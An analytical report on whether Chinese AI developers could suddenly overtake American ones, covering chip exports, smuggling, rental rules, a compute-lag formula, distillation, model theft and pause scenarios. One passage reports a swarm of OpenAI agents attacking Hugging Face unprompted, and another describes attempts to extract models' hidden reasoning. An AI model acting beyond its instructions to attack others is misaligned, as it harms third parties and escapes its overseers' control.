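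Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, could in theory already repeat an American training run from 2025 on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak at the precision common in training, Horinger could perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch estimates for GPT-5 in about 24 days. In practice, a developer would have to keep tens of thousands of unreliable chips working together for weeks, and would also need chips for experiments and for its customers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain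 long training runs.

### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

Chinese chips are scarce, so what Chinese developers can do depends heavily on how many American chips they can get. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US rules on direct sales, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

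An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It would also more than double the Chinese stock. It is unclear how many H200s have arrived. Beijing is an obstacle as well as Washington, since in 2025 it told companies to avoid an earlier Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

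Smugglers have also supplied large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of the total through 2025 to get 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first estimate adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The researchers assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each seller probably handles.

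The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, but trade records support the claim that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Renting chips abroad was simpler. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, so data centres for Chinese customers spread across South-East Asia. The Commerce Department began to close this route on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence when a foreign data centre, or several linked ones, provides a company headquartered in China with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

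The threshold is low, because 750 H100s running at the speed assumed for Horinger would need more than five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's November 2025 model. A company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, which would be enough for experiments and serving customers but not for one large training run.

It is uncertain how long the rule will last in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the US government was divided over issuing it. The law firm adds that the Commerce Department previously said export controls did not cover computing services, and had asked Congress for a law extending the controls to them.

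### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers were already having trouble by then, according to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It released GLM-5.4 instead, which has a quarter as many parameters, and GLM-5.5 may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. One insider blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. The new rule took effect only in November, so it cannot have caused the original delay, but it could prolong the delay.

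Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. An insider expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to all of them. Because a lag grows until the next release, doubling the interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, provided each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The national lag might change less, because DeepSeek or another company could release a better model between Moonshot's releases. These reports come from a few anonymous people, some of whom might want Washington to believe that its rules are working, or that they are too harsh.

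### From a compute gap to a lag in months

A simple model shows what lag to expect from a given shortage of compute. Suppose the United States always has k times as much compute as China, and both countries use the same algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a developer's effective compute is its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose this grows by a factor of g each year in both countries. After t years, Chinese effective compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ. It reaches today's American level when gᵗ = k, and solving for t and converting to months gives

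lag in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g).

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If algorithms also become 4.5 times as efficient each year, g is about 15, but if they become only 1.5 times as efficient, g is about 5.

| US compute advantage (k) | Lag if g = 15 | Lag if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 7 | 9 months | 15 months |
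| 10 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 16 | 12 months | 21 months |

Epoch's data suggest that g = 5 is too low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about a fifth of the training compute of the original GPT-4 and scored almost 14 points higher on the ECI. Algorithms would have had to improve by a factor of about 2.4 a year just to match GPT-4's score with that much compute. Multiplying this by hardware growth of 3.3 makes g at least 8, although some of R1's gain may have come from copying American models.

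Under this formula, the number of chips has little effect on the lag. Doubling k adds only three months if g is 15 and five months if g is 5, because a follower with half as much compute only has to wait for growth to double its effective compute.

Choosing k is harder than the formula suggests because national totals include many chips that aren't used to build leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's. If their lead in compute over Chinese rivals widens, the national ratio will understate the gap between leading developers. The model also assumes that k stays constant and that new algorithms reach both countries at the same time.

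### Testing the formula on two models

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. The ratio is almost 16, so with g = 15, the formula predicts a lag of about 12 months. Allowing for the three months between the releases would make the comparison fairer and raise the prediction to more than 13 months.

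The measured lag is much shorter. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 144.9 and came out less than seven months earlier, in April 2025. Faster growth can't explain the difference, because g would have to exceed 100. If g is 15, a seven-month lag corresponds to a roughly fivefold American advantage, so Kimi performed as if Moonshot had used three times its estimated compute.

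Errors in the estimates could explain all of this. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure "speculative", and if OpenAI used a third as much compute as Epoch thinks, the mismatch almost disappears. Compute is also only a rough predictor of scores. xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, about 120 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The formula would put Kimi 21 months behind Grok 4, but Kimi came out only four months later and scored just 2.4 points lower. Tuning to public tests may have raised Kimi's score, and the lag of eight to ten months on private tests is closer to the prediction.

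Imitation probably also explains some of the low figure for Kimi. Once an American company has released a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that the method works and don't need to use compute testing alternatives. The AI Futures Project argues that nobody keeps algorithmic secrets for long, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and study each other's products. But much of this saving is in experiments, and Epoch's figures cover only the training of the finished models. Imitation therefore helps explain Kimi's figure only if it also led Moonshot to a more efficient design.

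Post-training may be the largest part of the answer. Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model, in April and July 2025, and Epoch lists the same training compute for both. The July version scored almost six points higher, which equals nearly five months of progress at the frontier. Either Alibaba found a way to improve the model with very little compute, such as distillation, or Epoch's figure leaves out most of the compute that Alibaba spent on it after April.

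### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer writes many tasks, sends them to the model and saves the answers. It discards answers that fail some check, such as programs that don't run, and trains its own model to produce the remaining answers when given the same tasks. With full access to the stronger model, the developer could also copy the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next fragment of text, which show what other fragments were likely. Paying customers usually see only the text. The most valuable part is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so American companies have made that reasoning harder to see.

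Accusations of copying have grown quickly. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reported in April that American companies had complained of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million interactions. That month the White House accused groups, most of them Chinese, of copying American models on a large scale. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The increase may reflect better detection as well as more copying. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

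Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, though it could also have copied other models. One person told Reuters that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions another Reuters investigation, which examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. The American companies have a commercial interest in accusing Chinese developers of distillation and have not published enough for outsiders to check the accusation, but the evidence in this investigation does not come from them.

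If an average exchange contains 2,000 fragments of text, 200 million copied exchanges contain 400 billion. That is little compared with the many trillions used in pre-training, but it is a lot of high-quality material for post-training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. Chan told the House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have published real innovations which American researchers recognise. Both could be right, because distillation could save a follower a lot of money even if it improves models only to a limited extent.

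### Why copying does not put a follower ahead

The ceiling exists because the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, so it has no solution to copy when the teacher can't solve a problem. A follower also can't start until an American company has released its model, and then needs time to collect answers and train. Meanwhile, American companies may have a better model that they haven't released.

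A distilled model can sometimes beat its teacher. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of solving each programming task on each independent attempt. After four attempts per task, it will have solved about 97% of them at least once, since 0.4⁴ is about 3%. A developer can test all the programs and train the student only on those that work, and the student might then solve more than 60% on its first attempt. The student could also learn mathematics from one teacher and programming from another. But filtering works only where answers are easy to check, and the teacher's owner can do it too, with better access to the model and more compute.

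To surpass the models it learns from, a follower has to let its own model attempt problems that no teacher model can solve, then reinforce the attempts that work. That takes a lot of compute and good problems, both of which Chinese developers lack. Distillation therefore helps explain why the lag stays short, but it gives little reason to expect a Chinese model to take the lead.

If distillation has contributed a lot, the lag should grow in 2027 as American safeguards improve. But the limits on rented compute arrived at almost the same time as the safeguards, in late 2026, so a growing lag could have either cause. Chan expects the safeguards to slow minor releases first, because they affect post-training, and the compute limits to delay the large pre-training runs behind major releases. A slowdown in minor updates by companies with enough chips would be the clearest evidence that distillation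 had mattered.

### Talent, electricity, data and money

China has four times the American population, produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, generates about twice as much electricity, and has a government that collects enormous amounts of data. Many people think these advantages will eventually outweigh China's shortage of chips. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that they matter little for building better models in the near future.

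Chinese AI researchers are good, but many of them work in the United States. Of the Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American companies do.

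The AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that even a large advantage in talent would hardly matter because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, having 1,000 times as many top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". This seems too dismissive, because if the same relation holds for small numbers, four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast, which is a lot if it lasts for years. A stronger reason to discount a talent advantage is that Chinese developers do not have four times as many top researchers, and the migration figures give little reason to expect that they soon will.

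China has enough electricity to power many times more AI chips than it has. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all two million of China's H100-equivalents would need about 4.2 gigawatts, which is less than half of 1% of the country's average electricity output. Cheap electricity also makes inefficient chips less costly to run. China's advantage in electricity would matter more if American companies had chips they could not power.

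Chinese developers have no obvious advantage in data either. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat block other companies' web crawlers, so developers in both countries pre-train largely on the same Western internet. Post-training needs specialised material, such as difficult tasks with reliable ways of checking the answers, and government surveillance records would be a poor substitute. Qian describes the Chinese industry that supplies this material as far less developed than the American one.

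American companies generally have more money to spend on AI than Chinese companies. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and that export controls made compute 60% more expensive for them. If so, American companies were buying 6.4 times as much compute, which is close to the sevenfold American advantage when chips are counted by location.

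### What could change by the end of 2028

American policy could change China's compute stock faster than anything in China could. If the United States sold China three million H200s, the stock would rise from about two million H100-equivalents to five million. With g = 15 and all else equal, this would shorten the lag by about four months. Tighter controls would lengthen the lag, but more slowly, because China would keep the chips it already has.

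McGuire thinks that closing all the loopholes could produce an American lead "measured in years, not months". By the formula, a two-year lead requires a 225-fold American advantage if g is 15, or a 25-fold advantage if g is 5. A 225-fold advantage is very hard to imagine, but a 25-fold advantage is possible by 2028 if the United States stops nearly all smuggling, renting and legal sales of chips, and Huawei has only Chinese memory. McGuire's prediction therefore depends on slow progress in algorithms, very strict enforcement and an end to distillation.

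China could also concentrate its chips in one project. Its compute is now spread over dozens of companies. The AI Futures Project expected a single American company to hold 15 to 20% of the world's advanced compute by 2026 or 2027. If Beijing gave one project two thirds of China's 10% share, the leading American company would have only two to three times as much, and the lag under the formula would be three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project expected this concentration to begin in 2026, but in November Gul still described the industry as scattered. The other Chinese companies would have to give up most of their chips, and engineers would have to make Nvidia and Huawei hardware work together. Even then, China would still be behind unless the project found better algorithms or the Americans slowed down.

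Huawei's supply of memory could improve a lot in two years. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Chinese developers could also learn to train reliably on Huawei chips, and Chan thinks those who started early will have an advantage. Their access to American models for distillation could improve or worsen within months.

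China will take longer to develop the machines that make advanced chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, according to Chan, but commercial use is probably years away. Huawei hopes to work around the lack of these machines by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to use this method is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project thinks China could produce large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays weak, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. China's spare electricity would also start to help then, so its chances look considerably better if superhuman AI is a decade away than if it arrives by 2028.

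## How a Chinese developer could take the lead suddenly

If current trends in chips, copying and recruitment continue, the best Chinese model in 2029 will probably still be some months behind the best American one. A Chinese developer can take the lead before 2030 only if something breaks that pattern. This could be a far more efficient algorithm, a state project that pools the country's chips, the theft of a leading American model, AI systems that do AI research, or a slowdown or supply shock that holds American companies back.

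The lag formula gives a rough size for the jump. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about fivefold in seven months. A developer seven months behind therefore needs an advance equivalent to about a fivefold increase in effective compute to draw level, and a larger one to lead.

### A far more efficient algorithm

A company that can't buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has, and Chinese companies have become good at this. Chan described several of their methods to the House committee. In a mixture-of-experts design, the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each fragment of text, so a very large model needs much less computation to run. DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed to relate each fragment of a text to the others, and Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's method. Alibaba and Moonshot store parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory.

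Chris McGuire, writing for CFR, takes DeepSeek V4 as a sign that Chinese developers are largely keeping pace with American companies in efficiency, which falls short of a lead. Many of these efficiency gains make a model cheaper to run but no more capable. If algorithms normally become 4.5 times as efficient each year, a sudden fivefold gain confined to China would amount to about a year's progress.

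A shortage of chips gives developers more reason to look for new methods, but it also makes those methods harder to find, because researchers find them by running experiments, which require chips. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why developers with few chips should find better methods faster than developers with many. The AI Futures Project thinks the usual counterexample, DeepSeek's R1, is a weak one. Early reports put its cost at $6 million and later analysis put it nearer $1.6 billion, though the first figure probably covers a single training run and the second a whole stock of hardware. Western models released at about the same time probably also gave better results for their price.

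If a Chinese company did find a method worth a tenfold gain, it would go from seven months behind to about three months ahead. The old lag would return once American companies used the method too, on far more chips. In November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek released an early version of R1 and reported similar results on some mathematics tests, without having seen how OpenAI built its model. American companies would probably not need much longer to copy a Chinese method, since they have more chips to test their guesses on.

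Secrecy could help the Chinese company keep its lead for a while. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed. But methods rarely stay secret for long in this industry.

A method that made extra chips almost useless would be much more disruptive, because an American company would gain little by running it on a larger scale. Past experience suggests that such a method is unlikely. Anthropic attributes most of the historical gains in AI to using more compute, and although it has an interest in that view, its competitors' growing spending on chips suggests that they agree. A Chinese lead of a few months by this route is possible before 2030 but unlikely, and a lead of a year or more is very unlikely.

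### A state project that pools the country's chips

China's chips are spread across dozens of companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI compute, while OpenAI had 5 to 10% and Google had about 15%. American companies' lead in compute has grown since then. The project imagined Beijing gathering 10% of the world total into one national effort.

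Control of such a pool would give DeepSeek ten times as much compute, which is worth about ten months of progress. That is more than the seven months by which Chinese models now lag, but the lag is that short partly because they follow American models. ChinaTalk estimates that with nobody to follow, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. The extra compute would reduce that to three or four months. Copying could shorten the remaining gap, but it would stop helping once DeepSeek reached the frontier and had nobody left to copy.

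The chips would also have to come from companies that need them. DeepSeek has admitted that it can't offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacks the chips. If the government took chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, it would slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry, which its own policy is meant to promote.

Pooling chips would be harder to hide than what the project achieved with them. Companies that had lost most of their chips would release weaker models and turn customers away, and foreigners would notice, even if they learned nothing about the project. China's effort to build its own chip industry, which Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", is a partial precedent. Reuters found out about one of its most sensitive achievements, the prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen, years before the machine could be used commercially. However, only projects that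 leak become public, so one leak is weak evidence of how many others have stayed secret. A smaller project would be easier to hide but would gain less from pooling.

Beijing could well pool a large share of China's chips before 2030 if its leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power. Pooling alone would probably bring China within a few months of the frontier, but it is unlikely to put China in the lead unless American companies also slow down.

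### The theft of a leading model

A trained model is a file of numbers. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report as evidence that American companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so. That report is two years old, and it describes an opportunity for theft rather than an actual theft.

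A Chinese developer that stole an American company's model would start with the same model the company had on the day of the theft. Both would then keep improving it, and the one with more chips would move faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. At that ratio, the Chinese developer would make a little over half a month's progress for each month of progress by the American company. It would be almost three months behind again after half a year, and nearly six months behind after a year.

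In *AI 2027*, a similar scenario from the AI Futures Project, Chinese spies steal an American model called Agent-2, but a shortage of chips keeps the leading Chinese company from passing its American rival. A reader's reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) puts the Chinese company two months behind after the theft, down from six months a year earlier.

A Chinese company could appear to take the lead by stealing an American model. If an American company kept a finished model in-house for three months, and a Chinese company stole it on the first day and released it within weeks, the Chinese company would top every public ranking until the American release. This would count as a leap under the suddenness rule, because a Chinese system would have jumped to the frontier. But it would not make China first to superhuman AI, since the original would have passed the test before the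 copy did.

The thief might also gain ground faster than we would expect from its chips alone, because it could skip safety tests and the victim might stop work for weeks to investigate. Even so, a few weeks of work at half the victim's normal speed would help it little. Theft is a poor way to stay at the frontier, but it is probably the most likely way for a Chinese developer to jump there before 2030, because it needs only one success by a capable intelligence service and no scientific discovery.

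### AI systems that do AI research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If a Chinese developer found a better way to use AI to develop AI, each improvement would speed up the next, and the developer might pass its rivals within months.

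But a process that feeds on itself usually favours whoever is ahead. In an invented example, the frontier score is 100 at the end of 2026 and rises by 15 points in 2027, 30 in 2028 and 60 in 2029. The best Chinese model always has the score the frontier had seven months earlier.

| End of year | Frontier | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 115 | 106 | 9 |
| 2028 | 145 | 128 | 17 |
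| 2029 | 205 | 170 | 35 |

The lag stays at seven months, but the capability gap roughly quadruples. In the last year, the Chinese model gains more than 40 points, almost three times the frontier's gain in 2027. Newspapers would probably report an astonishing Chinese acceleration, although China would be no closer to leading.

A follower has to improve faster than the leader to overtake it, and a shortage of chips makes this difficult. Even AI systems that can replace human researchers need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore leads to better algorithms, and then to a lasting lead. McGuire suspects that the American lead is already growing for this reason, though the measured lag doesn't yet show it clearly.

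According to Anthropic, Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research, so they can in effect rent automated researchers from the companies they are trying to catch up with. This may keep the lag from growing, but they can't rent the systems that American companies don't release.

A follower could also shift chips from serving customers to research, but it may not gain much by doing so. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which an AI company already uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable. A Chinese company that raised this share from 64% to 100% would multiply its research compute by only 1.6, far too little to offset an American advantage of 3.5 times or more.

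If further improvement became very hard for everyone, the Chinese developer would catch up but then face the same difficulty. The most realistic way for it to pass the leader is for the leader to hold back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the leader do so under legal speed limits that would prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving AI. Without such limits, automated research is more likely to extend the American lead before 2030 than to end it.

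### A slowdown at American companies

Amodei wants American companies to slow down so that safety research can keep up. He was alarmed by the faster progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposes putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with China. In a passage Qian quotes, he accepts that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

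To see what that means, take a lag of seven months and suppose that every American company stops completely. The result depends on whether Chinese companies can keep up their pace with nothing new to copy:

| Length of American pause | China keeps its old pace | China can only follow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | 5 months ahead | Level |

A three-month pause leaves the United States ahead in both cases. If China can only follow, the lag later returns to seven months, because Chinese companies eventually reach the same three months without new American models. With a 12-month pause, whether the United States stays ahead depends on which column is more accurate.

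ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. If that is right, Chinese companies could catch up by copying during a 12-month pause, but they could take the lead only if the pause lasted longer than 13 or 14 months, because they would need that long to pass the American level on their own. The evidence for this estimate is thin. ChinaTalk starts from a 16-fold American advantage in compute, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and then attributes half of the loss of that lead to distillation, based partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. If Chinese companies have instead become better at research than their compute suggests, a 12-month pause could put them several months ahead.

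An American slowdown would slow China in other ways. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk adds that if American companies kept training but delayed each release by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from. The true gap might hardly change, although China would look closer in the public rankings.

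Theft makes even a short pause dangerous. If a Chinese developer stole the best American model on the day a pause began, and then worked at the speed Parrack's figures imply, a little over half the usual American rate, it would be about a month and a half ahead after three months and about six months ahead after twelve. A country planning a pause would therefore have good reason to secure its models first. Parrack makes nearly the opposite point, that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. Both points are reasonable, but if the slowdown is severe, it matters whether the models are secured before it begins.

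### How long the pauses are likely to be

Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. No Chinese company took the lead in the meantime, which is unsurprising because OpenAI's competitors had not all stopped and the delays were shorter than Chinese companies' lag.

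Ordinary safety rules would cost even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of current safety proposals at perhaps 1 or 2%. The lag formula implies that losing 2% of effective compute sets a country back about three days.

Many safety researchers want much more than that. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but even one year is close to the point at which China might pull ahead. Larsen and Dean propose that, from January 2027, companies be allowed to spend at most 15% of their compute on improving capabilities. They estimate this would delay the explosive phase of automated research by about a year.

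The effect of such a cap on the ranking depends on how much compute each side starts with. Suppose an American company cuts the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 15% while its Chinese rival stays at 64%. If the American company has 3.5 times as much compute as its rival, as Parrack estimates, the rival ends up with slightly more research compute. If it has 16 times as much, the ratio ChinaTalk uses for the two countries' leading companies, it still has almost four times as much research compute as its rival. People who disagree only about the compute ratio could therefore disagree about who would lead after a slowdown.

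Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making superhuman AI safe will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China. On this view, it makes little difference whether the lead is seven months or fourteen, but the length matters a great deal to politicians deciding whether to accept any slowdown. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that with China only six to nine months behind, "every month counts". The same figures also support a pause of a month or two, since it would use up only part of the lead.

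American companies could also recover quickly. Parrack argues that their main advantage is compute, which keeps growing while research slows. After a year's pause, they would have far more chips than when they stopped, and they could study whatever Chinese companies had released. A five-month Chinese lead might then last only one or two releases. It would determine which country reached superhuman AI first only if superhuman AI were within reach during those months.

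The simplest way for China to take the lead is for the United States to halt AI development for a long time, but such a halt is unlikely before 2030 without an agreement that also binds China. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Trump called demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Chinese lead that resulted from an American halt would also not count as a leap.

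### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the world's best AI chips, including Nvidia's, so a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cut off most of America's supply. The United States would keep the chips it already owned. The earlier estimates of production and stocks imply that it will have about 29 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and that China will have about 3 million, not counting any new imports. If deliveries from Taiwan stopped on that date, no chips wore out, and Chinese factories added a million H100-equivalents a year, China would have about 6 million at the end of 2029, and the American advantage would have fallen from tenfold to fivefold.

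This would probably not shorten the lag, because China's effective compute would grow much more slowly without new chips from Taiwan. If efficiency increased 4.5-fold a year and Chinese hardware grew by only about a quarter, China would take almost a year to close a fivefold gap. The gap in capability would be smaller than before, but China would take longer to close it.

A million chips a year is also a generous assumption, because Huawei needs foreign memory and has relied on wafers from TSMC, and a war would threaten both. Fighting might also damage data centres or lead either government to take over chips for military use, and these effects could easily outweigh those of chip supply. On supply alone, a war is unlikely to give China a sudden lead before 2030. A supply cut that lasted well into the 2030s would favour China more, because its own factories would keep adding chips.

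### Whether China is aiming at superhuman AI

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise productivity throughout the economy, including in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and don't have AGI as their goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which relays an article from *Foreign Policy*, notes that it is unclear exactly what the percentages measure. Robotics is also a priority and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. One manufacturer, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

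Some of the companies are more ambitious. Chan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI, and they are among the developers with the best chance of doing so. Founders may say this to impress investors or recruits. But a company that wants AGI can look for a better algorithm without an order from Beijing, so we can infer little about that route from the government's priorities. Those priorities matter much more for pooling, which only the state could impose, and for a large espionage operation.

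Public plans about factories and hospitals are weak evidence of whether a government has a secret AGI programme, because a government with one would publish much the same plans. Where the money and chips go is better evidence. China has few chips, and a chip that is serving customers can't be used for a secret training run. The amounts going into adoption and robotics therefore support Chan's account, at least for 2026.

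The government could change its mind quickly. Chan describes how American restrictions, first on Huawei and later on advanced chips, turned a slow effort to build a chip industry into a national priority. An American breakthrough that frightened Beijing could do the same for superhuman AI. But Chinese regulators have said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Officials who believe this have reason not to rush, but also reason to fear that the United States will get there first.

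### Four scenarios and the interests behind them

The best-known published scenarios disagree about how close China will come:

| Scenario | Where China ends up | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 3 to 6 months behind through 2028, or less for a time after a theft | American companies have more compute, even after China pools its chips |
| AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins* | Nearly level by 2030, or well behind until 2035 and beyond | How strictly the United States enforces its chip controls |
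| Anthropic, first scenario for 2028 | 12 to 24 months behind, with the gap growing | The United States closes the loopholes in its controls and stops distillation |
| Anthropic, second scenario for 2028 | A few months behind, but using AI more widely | The United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls |

None of the forecasts describes a sudden Chinese lead. Anthropic comes closest in its introduction, where it writes that in the second scenario Chinese companies will have caught up with and even overtaken America. The scenario itself is much less alarming. Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones, and China gains its advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

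Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject. It competes with Chinese developers and says they copy its models, and the paper ends with a call for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown would tend to protect whichever company was in front. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei called China the country most likely to surpass the United States. That may be true only because no other country is close, and it doesn't establish how likely China is to succeed.

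Other American companies have used the same fear for different purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has used the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against safety regulation, while Amodei uses it to argue for chip controls. Chinese state media also have a motive for calling Amodei's proposals an attempt at containment, because Beijing wants the controls lifted.

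The AI Futures Project has less commercial interest in the answer, but it wrote *Why America Wins* to defend its scenario against critics who thought it had underestimated China. Its members say they worry most about AI escaping human control and would prefer an international agreement to a race. That preference might lead them to exaggerate the danger of racing, but it gives them no clear reason to make China look weak.

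They expect that China could be nearly level by 2030 if enforcement is weak. This deserves some caution because it rests on figures for 2024 and 2025, and the American advantage in compute has probably grown since. But if they are right, a Chinese developer in 2030 would no longer need a fivefold gain to take the lead. With a lag of one month, an algorithm that saved a quarter of the compute would be enough.

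## How past predictions of sudden technological breakthroughs turned out

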